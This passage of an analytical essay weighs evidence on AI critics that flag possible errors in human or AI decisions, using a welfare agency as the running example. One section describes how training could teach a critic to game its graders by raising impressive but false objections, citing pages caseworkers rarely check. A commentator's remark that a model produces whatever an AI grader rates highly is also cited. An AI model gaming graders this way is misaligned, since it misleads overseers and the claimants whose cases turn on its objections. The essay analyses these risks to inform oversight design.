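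The experiment therefore doesn't show that objections reduce overreliance without reducing correct reliance. If overall accuracy didn't change, correct reliance fell. Accuracy may have risen by too little for the study to detect, but the measured effect was more doubt. This is unsurprising, since the second model was right on only 8 of the 20 reviews and people couldn't verify either answer from the highlighted words.

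*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) found a clearer benefit when people chose which legal provision to cite in reporting illegal online content. It compared conventional explanations of an AI's suggestion with "evaluative" help, which sets out the evidence for and against the possible answers. When the AI was wrong, people given evaluative help chose the correct provision more often, and their mistakes were less serious. The benefit was smaller when the AI's suggestion was completely out of scope, which people noticed more easily anyway. These results cover only cases in which the AI was wrong, and in those cases almost anything that makes people doubt the AI should help.

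### AI critics for text, code and research

OpenAI researchers were among the first to train models to help people find mistakes in AI output. In *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. McAleese and colleagues (2024) studied computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone but reported fewer bugs that did not exist, so they helped mainly by filtering out the critic's false objections.

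More recent work includes a task much like reviewing benefit claims. If someone sued over a debt does not respond, a court can issue a default judgment, ruling for the company that sued without hearing the other side. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that helps people check whether a case meets the legal requirements, such as whether the company can show that it owns the debt. The assistant cites the documents it relies on.

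People were 5.3 percentage points more accurate with the assistant and checked each requirement 24 to 34 percent faster. Their confidence did not rise significantly. They generally made fewer false identifications without missing more, so they were better at telling cases apart, not just more suspicious. The assistant supplied evidence rather than objecting to someone else's decision, but the result is encouraging for an objection that directs a caseworker to a specific page.

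Recognizing a mistake doesn't always lead people to act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos, saw assessments from a panel of three AI agents, and could then revise their ratings. The researchers had planted errors in some of the assessments. Experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and wrongly disputed 10 percent of the correct assessments. But they revised their own ratings about as often after a planted error (21 percent of cases) as after a correct assessment (17 percent).

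In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. An AI critic may similarly notice that a rejection ignores the insurer's letter but miss that the agency never asked the claimant for a letter. No people used the systems, so the test measures how many errors AI critics could point out, but it doesn't measure how many a reader would then correct.

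Experts find some of these objections valuable. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI reviews of papers from Nature family journals. One AI reviewer detected that a paper had reported numbers in the wrong order, which produced an impossible heart rate. Another was the only reviewer to flag that a paper described a device as both uncoated and coated.

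AAAI, a large AI conference, added AI reviews to its usual human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 34 percent of authors thought the AI had raised important points missing from the human reviews, while 38 percent thought it had not. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine measures of quality, but also thought them more likely to exaggerate minor problems and to contain technical errors. These opinions do not show whether the conference made better decisions.

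### AI support for people who disagree

AI can also support a person who is already in the minority. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested two ways of doing this with 96 people in South Korea, divided into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group chose a new team leader in one task and a contractor in the other. Instructions steered the seniors toward a safe option and the junior toward a riskier one. The junior believed the seniors would decide whether to award a bonus, so disagreeing was risky.

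Every group completed one task without AI. In the other task, half the groups had an AI that questioned the majority's view after every eight messages. The remaining groups had the same AI, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this feature. The researchers expected the feature to protect the junior, because nobody could tell which objections came from a person.

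The juniors rated their experience on scales from 1 to 7:

| Average rating by juniors | No AI | AI raised its own objections | AI also posted the junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the discussion | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

When the AI raised only its own objections, juniors felt less isolated and more satisfied. When it also posted the juniors' objections, they felt less safe and more marginalized than with no AI, even though they could disagree anonymously. They typed more, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

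Interviews suggest why the private messages backfired. Some seniors dismissed the AI's posts, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The juniors then watched the group ignore arguments they had privately sent to the AI. They also had to wait for the AI's turn to speak, and some worried about who would be responsible if its version of their argument changed the decision. People tend to discount objections from an assigned devil's advocate, and here some seniors discounted the juniors' sincere objections because they seemed automatic.

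The tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment could not measure accuracy. Groups chose the seniors' option about 80 percent of the time, and the researchers say the AI left the final decisions largely unchanged. Only 12 juniors tried each version, and they were defending positions the researchers had assigned them. The results are still a warning against presenting a caseworker's objection as the software's to protect the caseworker from a manager. Some managers may take the objection less seriously, and the caseworker may feel worse for having tried.

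### Reviewing decisions that are already final

The closest thing to a test of stored objections is a study from two Dutch hospitals. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, ran software on 25,104 chest X-rays after radiologists had signed the reports. One program looked for abnormalities in the images, another extracted the findings from the written reports, and the system flagged cases where their results differed.

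The software flagged 5,289 cases. A radiologist employed by its maker reviewed them all in under five hours and sent 47 back to the hospitals, whose own radiologists confirmed 35 as important missed findings. Most were possible lung nodules. In one case, a radiologist had reported that the X-ray of a 63-year-old woman with ovarian cancer was normal. The software marked a spot in her right lung, and a more detailed scan showed that the cancer had spread there.

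The reviewers found real errors in finished reports, but every case they saw came with an objection, so the study does not show how many errors they would have found by rereading the same X-rays without one. Nobody reread the cases the software had not flagged, so the number of errors it missed is also unknown. *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software* describes a similar check of head scans for bleeding, in which a specialist reviewed only the disagreements.

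The software also produced these objections during the audit, whereas a stored objection would date from the original decision. A new objection may be better for finding errors. An agency that has kept the claimant's documents can use a current model to check an old rejection, which may reveal things the original panel missed. A stored objection is more useful if the documents are gone, or if someone wants to know what the agency could have known at the time.

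The results for live objections may not carry over to later review. A radiologist who receives an alert has just read the scan, and may correct a slip at once or defend the first judgment. An appeals officer has no earlier judgment of their own to defend, but may know less about the case. In the Dutch study, the outside radiologist could not see patients' earlier images. The hospitals rejected three of the 47 findings because those images showed a known abnormality that had not changed.

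A randomized test at the welfare agency could show whether stored objections help. It could assign appeals officers to see the third model's original reasons, only the "2–1" vote, a new critique from a current model, or no objection. If the original reasons led to no more correct decisions than the vote alone, any benefit of the record would come from alerting officers to the disagreement. If the new critique worked just as well as the original reasons, the agency could correct its mistakes by keeping the claimants' documents and generating new critiques from them, without storing the old objections.

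## Would AI critics raise too many false or tactical objections?

An AI critic can catch most of an agency's mistakes and still be wrong in most of its objections. Suppose the welfare agency makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong. A critic that flags 80 percent of the wrong decisions and 10 percent of the 9,800 right ones raises 160 sound objections and 980 false alarms, so only about one objection in seven is sound.

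### Which rate matters most

The ratio of sound objections to false alarms is

(wrong decisions / right decisions) × (share of wrong decisions flagged / share of right decisions flagged).

In the example, this ratio is (200 / 9,800) × (80 / 10) = 0.16, or about one sound objection for every six false alarms. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Sound objections | False alarms | Share of objections that are sound |
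|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| Critic flags every wrong decision | 200 | 980 | 17% |
| 4% of decisions are wrong | 320 | 960 | 25% |
| Critic flags 5% of right decisions | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| Critic flags 1% of right decisions | 160 | 98 | 62% |
| 0.5% of decisions are wrong | 40 | 995 | 4% |

The best way to make the critic's objections more reliable is to reduce its false-alarm rate. Catching every error would barely help. Halving the false-alarm rate would help about as much as doubling the share of decisions that are wrong, but the agency wants fewer errors. If its models improve until only 0.5 percent of decisions are wrong, only 4 percent of the same critic's objections will be right.

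The agency can also choose where to use the critic. If the critic reviews only decisions on claims with missing papers, and a quarter of those decisions are wrong, 73 percent of its objections will be sound.

Measured false-alarm rates can exceed 10 percent. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tested models that judge whether another model's response is harmful. On borderline responses, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of the 9 harmful ones but also flagged 25.8 percent of the harmless ones. The older GPT-4o-mini flagged 58.1 percent of the harmless ones. If a critic had GPT-5.6 Sol's rates and 2 percent of decisions were wrong, about one in fifteen of its objections would be sound. Critics should do better on ordinary decisions, because borderline cases are unusually hard.

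Objections can be worth checking even if only one in seven is correct. If a caseworker needs five minutes to check an objection, the agency spends about 36 minutes for each error it finds, compared with more than four hours if it rechecks decisions at random. These time estimates hold only if people keep checking after many false alarms. In the German mammography study, only about one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis, yet radiologists seem to have been more accurate with the software.

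### Doctors and drug alerts

Hospitals have long experience with frequent warnings. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software may warn of an allergy, a risky dose or a dangerous combination with another drug. The doctor can change the order or override the alert.

The review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* covered 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 percent of alerts. Doctors don't necessarily heed severe warnings more often. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* cites a study by Edrees and colleagues in which doctors overrode 87.3 percent of the most serious interaction alerts. More than half of the alerts in that study were about combining the anti-nausea drug ondansetron with drugs that affect the heart's rhythm, and doctors overrode 96.5 percent of those.

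Overriding an alert can be the right decision. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 percent across the 23 studies, partly because the studies covered different kinds of alert and used different criteria.

A doctor can also override an alert and still act on it. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) covers 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital, where doctors overrode 92.2 percent. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33 percent) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1 percent). If they did, the warning worked even though the software counted it as overridden. But some doctors may have picked any reason that let them continue.

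Showing fewer warnings might help. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where the software left out many unimportant interaction alerts and staff accepted 40 percent of the rest. That rate is higher than at many hospitals, but the study didn't compare the same doctors with and without the filter. In a sample of 496 overrides by the 62 staff who overrode alerts most often, 32 percent were judged inappropriate. Some of these put patients at risk of heart damage or a dangerous fall in blood pressure.

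Another approach is to make alerts harder to dismiss. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where doctors had to phone a pharmacist for a password that changed daily before they could override a warning. They still overrode 65.3 percent of alerts. The call made sure they had heard the pharmacist's reasons, but it took up two people's time for every false alarm.

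### Programmers and AI code reviewers

AI critics now comment on many pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Companies that sell these critics report good results. In a 2025 survey by one vendor, Qodo, 81 percent of users said code quality had improved. Independent researchers have measured what programmers did with the comments, and their results depend heavily on what they counted.

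*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counted how often somebody marked a comment as resolved. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, counting a suggestion as adopted only if the code moved closer to it and the change survived in the final version. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) cites a third measure, the share of comments that programmers addressed.

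| Measure | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Comments marked as resolved (Cynthia and colleagues) | 55% for Codex, 67% for Cursor, 73% for Copilot | Not measured |
| Suggestions adopted (Zhong and colleagues) | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Comments addressed (analysis cited by Chowdhury and Ferdous) | 0.9% to 19.2% | 60% |

The first row is the most favorable to AI reviewers because a programmer can mark a comment as resolved without changing the code. The other two rows suggest that programmers act on human reviewers' suggestions at least three times as often as on AI reviewers' suggestions.

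AI critics can raise many useful objections even when people adopt only a small share of them. In Zhong and colleagues' data, AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and human reviewers made 25,673. Multiplying by the adoption rates gives about 14,600 adopted suggestions from AI and 14,500 from humans. But programmers also had to deal with roughly 73,000 AI suggestions that they did not adopt, compared with 11,000 from humans. Adoption also doesn't prove that a suggestion was good. On average, adopted AI suggestions made the code slightly more complex, while adopted human ones made it slightly simpler.

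Chowdhury and Ferdous argue that useless comments lead people to abandon pull requests. Of the pull requests that only AI had reviewed, programmers merged 45 percent into the main code, compared with 68 percent of those that only humans had reviewed. In 60 percent of the 98 abandoned AI-only pull requests that the researchers examined, at most 30 percent of the comments raised an important problem, such as a crash, a security hole or slow code. But they did not examine the comments on merged pull requests, which may have had just as small a share of important comments. They also identified important comments partly by keywords, which can miss a serious objection phrased in unusual words.

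### How training can reward posturing

Training can lead an AI critic to raise objections that merely look good, even though it has no career to advance. Developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. If such objections score well, the critic will learn to produce them, whether or not it has anything like a motive.

The simplest mistake is to reward a critic for each fault it finds and ignore its false alarms. Any objection with the slightest chance of being right then pays. Suppose instead that a sound objection earns 1 point and a false alarm costs *c* points. If the critic thinks an objection has probability *p* of being sound, raising it pays on average when

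*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

With no penalty, the confidence threshold for objecting is zero. It rises to 50 percent with a penalty of 1 and to 80 percent with a penalty of 4. An agency that considers a missed error much worse than a wasted check might set the penalty, *c*, at 0.25, which puts the threshold at 20 percent.

Rewarding a critic only for overall accuracy could cause the opposite problem by teaching it never to object. The critic in the opening example flags 160 wrong decisions and leaves 8,820 right ones alone, so it is right about 8,980 of the 10,000. A critic that never objects is right about 9,800, because only 200 of the decisions are wrong.

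A critic could also be rewarded for convincing a judge, either a person or another model. The formula still applies, but *p* becomes the probability that the judge will accept the objection. The critic would earn a full point for an imaginary fault if the judge believed it, and nothing for a serious fault that the judge could not follow. In the benefit case, such a critic might learn to cite page numbers confidently because caseworkers rarely look at the cited pages.

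Models seem to learn what graders like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is a commentator's impression of a general-purpose model, not a measurement of an AI critic.

### Invented and trivial faults

McAleese and colleagues also report in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that models invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. CriticGPT, which OpenAI had trained as a critic, did both much less often than ChatGPT, so training can reduce the problem as well as cause it.

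However, models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. McAleese and colleagues therefore built a search method that generates alternative critiques and uses a trained scoring model to choose among them. They could adjust the search to get longer critiques that caught more bugs or shorter ones with fewer false claims. An agency with many caseworkers could choose longer critiques than an agency with few.

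Studies of AI code reviewers give some idea of how often objections are wrong in everyday use. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of AI comments that nobody had marked as resolved. In 114 of them, the programmer had accepted the comment. Among the other 356, 67 (19 percent) contained a wrong suggestion, but only 4 contained an outright fabrication. More often, in 112 cases, the programmer rejected the comment because they had written the code that way on purpose. Those comments may have been reasonable given the information the AI had, which did not include the programmer's intentions.

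Zhong and colleagues examined 383 suggestions that programmers had answered but not adopted. Of these, 28.7 percent were incorrect and 16.4 percent were unnecessary. In another 24 percent, the programmer fixed the problem differently, so the objection may have been right even though the proposed fix was not.

Neither sample can be used to calculate an overall false-alarm rate, because most comments that programmers don't act on get no reply. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, only 1,056 of 15,652 unresolved comments received a reply. A false objection also doesn't show whether the critic misunderstood the code or had learned that objecting is rewarded.

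### When critics judge research proposals

A critic's objections are worth reading only if it does better than chance. A critic that flags half of the agency's wrong decisions and half of its right ones raises 100 sound objections and 4,900 false alarms. That makes 2 percent of its objections sound, the same share of wrong decisions the agency would expect to find by picking decisions at random.

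Some models perform about this poorly when they judge plans for AI safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals, asking which proposal in each pair was better. Experienced researchers had already scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, and only scores from researchers who felt strongly confident.

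The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference 60 percent of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

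The comparison with people also counts less against the models than it seems to. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the human judges had talked to each other while the models had not. The benchmark's creators confirmed this, and also that researchers agreed more often than chance only after discussion and only when they were strongly confident. So for many proposals, even experts may not know which objections are right.

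Models seem to be better at planning a study than at deciding what is worth studying. In a political science test that Hall and Myers (2026) report in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. An agency may likewise get more from a critic that checks whether a rejection accounts for the insurer's letter than from one that judges whether the rule on insurance payments is wise.

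### Ranking objections and limiting their number

If a critic can distinguish its strong objections from its weak ones, the agency can show caseworkers only the strong ones. Suppose the critic in the opening example assigns high confidence to half of its 160 sound objections and a tenth of its 980 false alarms. The caseworkers then see 178 objections instead of 1,140, and 80 of the 178, or 45 percent, are sound. However, they miss the other 80 sound objections.

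Ranking objections by the critic's confidence fails if the critic is confident about the wrong ones. *Jev-as-a-Reward* includes ten harmful responses that an earlier judge had confidently passed as safe. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one, and it was the same one. A second critic may therefore miss the first one's confident mistakes. Asking a model to rank the objections can also make decisions worse. When GPT-4o judged split votes, it reversed more right decisions than wrong ones.

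If a critic may object only 200 times in 10,000 decisions, it has to choose which objections to make, and each could carry more weight, as a rare dissent does in the appeals courts. But the limit raises the share of sound objections only if the critic is better than chance at picking them. If it picks 200 of its 1,140 objections at random, about 28 will be sound, the same one in seven as before.

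A fixed limit is also dangerous when errors come in batches. If a faulty instruction on insurance money causes 500 wrong rejections in a month, a critic limited to 200 objections must leave at least 300 unmentioned. The agency could avoid this by counting objections to the same rule as one, so that a caseworker could check the argument once and apply the answer to the whole group. A similar approach would have helped with the ondansetron alerts, since a hospital could have set one policy on the drug instead of asking each doctor every time.

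The form and timing of objections may matter as much as their number. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, analyzed more than 22,000 comments by 16 AI review tools. Programmers were more likely to change their code when comments were concise, included code, or came from reviews the programmers had started themselves. People who ask for a review probably already suspect a problem, so this last finding does not show that critics should review only when asked. Critics that did so would also miss mistakes that nobody suspects.

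### Scoring critics against later outcomes

The agency could instead require the critic to state how likely each decision is to be wrong, and later compare that number with what happened. A common method is the Brier score, which charges a penalty of

(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the decision was wrong and 0 if it was right. Suppose a critic believes that a decision has a 30 percent chance of being wrong. If it says so, its average penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If it exaggerates and says 90 percent, the average penalty is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57. Its best strategy is always to state what it believes, so this kind of score discourages both exaggeration and silence.

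It is hard to find out which decisions were wrong. If the agency counts an objection as sound whenever a caseworker accepts it, it again rewards the critic for being convincing. If it waits for appeals, it learns nothing about the decisions that claimants don't appeal. Even an override can be misleading, as with the drug alerts, because a doctor who overrides a warning may act on it later.

A better method is to have an experienced officer fully recheck a random sample of decisions without seeing the critic's opinion. Measuring false alarms this way takes fairly little work. If the officer rechecks 100 of the critic's objections, about 14 will turn out to be sound. Measuring missed errors takes much more work. The critic in the example misses 40 errors among the 8,860 decisions it does not flag, so the officer would have to recheck more than 2,000 of those decisions to find ten errors. The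 agency could save effort by planting known errors in test files, as Litvak did with psychology papers, although a critic might be better or worse at finding planted errors than real ones.

### Storing everything and showing little

The agency could store all 1,140 objections with the files and show caseworkers only the 178 that the critic is most confident about. Storage costs little, and a false alarm that caseworkers don't see wastes nobody's time unless someone reopens the claim.

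The stored objections should also be more reliable in appealed cases, because people are more likely to appeal wrong decisions than right ones. If 20 percent of appealed decisions are wrong, and the critic flags the same shares of wrong and right decisions as before, 67 percent of its objections in those files will be sound, compared with 14 percent across all files. An appeals officer would therefore have good reason to read an objection that was not worth a caseworker's time when the decision was made.

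The rate will be lower if claimants mostly appeal obvious errors that caseworkers had already corrected, or if the critic tends to miss the errors that lead to appeals. No known study has tested this arrangement. An officer who sees a stored objection might give it too much weight, so the file should state how often the critic's objections have been sound.

Hidden objections can also point to a faulty instruction, but 300 similar complaints might all repeat the same misunderstanding by the critic, so the number alone doesn't prove that the instruction is wrong. Somebody at the agency has to search the log regularly and check the instruction itself, or nobody will notice the pattern until an inquiry finds it.

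Keeping objections that no caseworker has read creates a legal and political risk for the agency. If a rejection turns out to be wrong, the log will show that the agency's own software had flagged it. The agency could reply that it had stored almost a thousand false alarms alongside the 160 sound objections and could not have checked them all. That defense would be more convincing if the agency had a written policy, set in advance, for choosing which objections to show caseworkers. Without such a policy, managers might prefer to keep no log, as some people on the Post Office's weekly calls preferred to keep no minutes.
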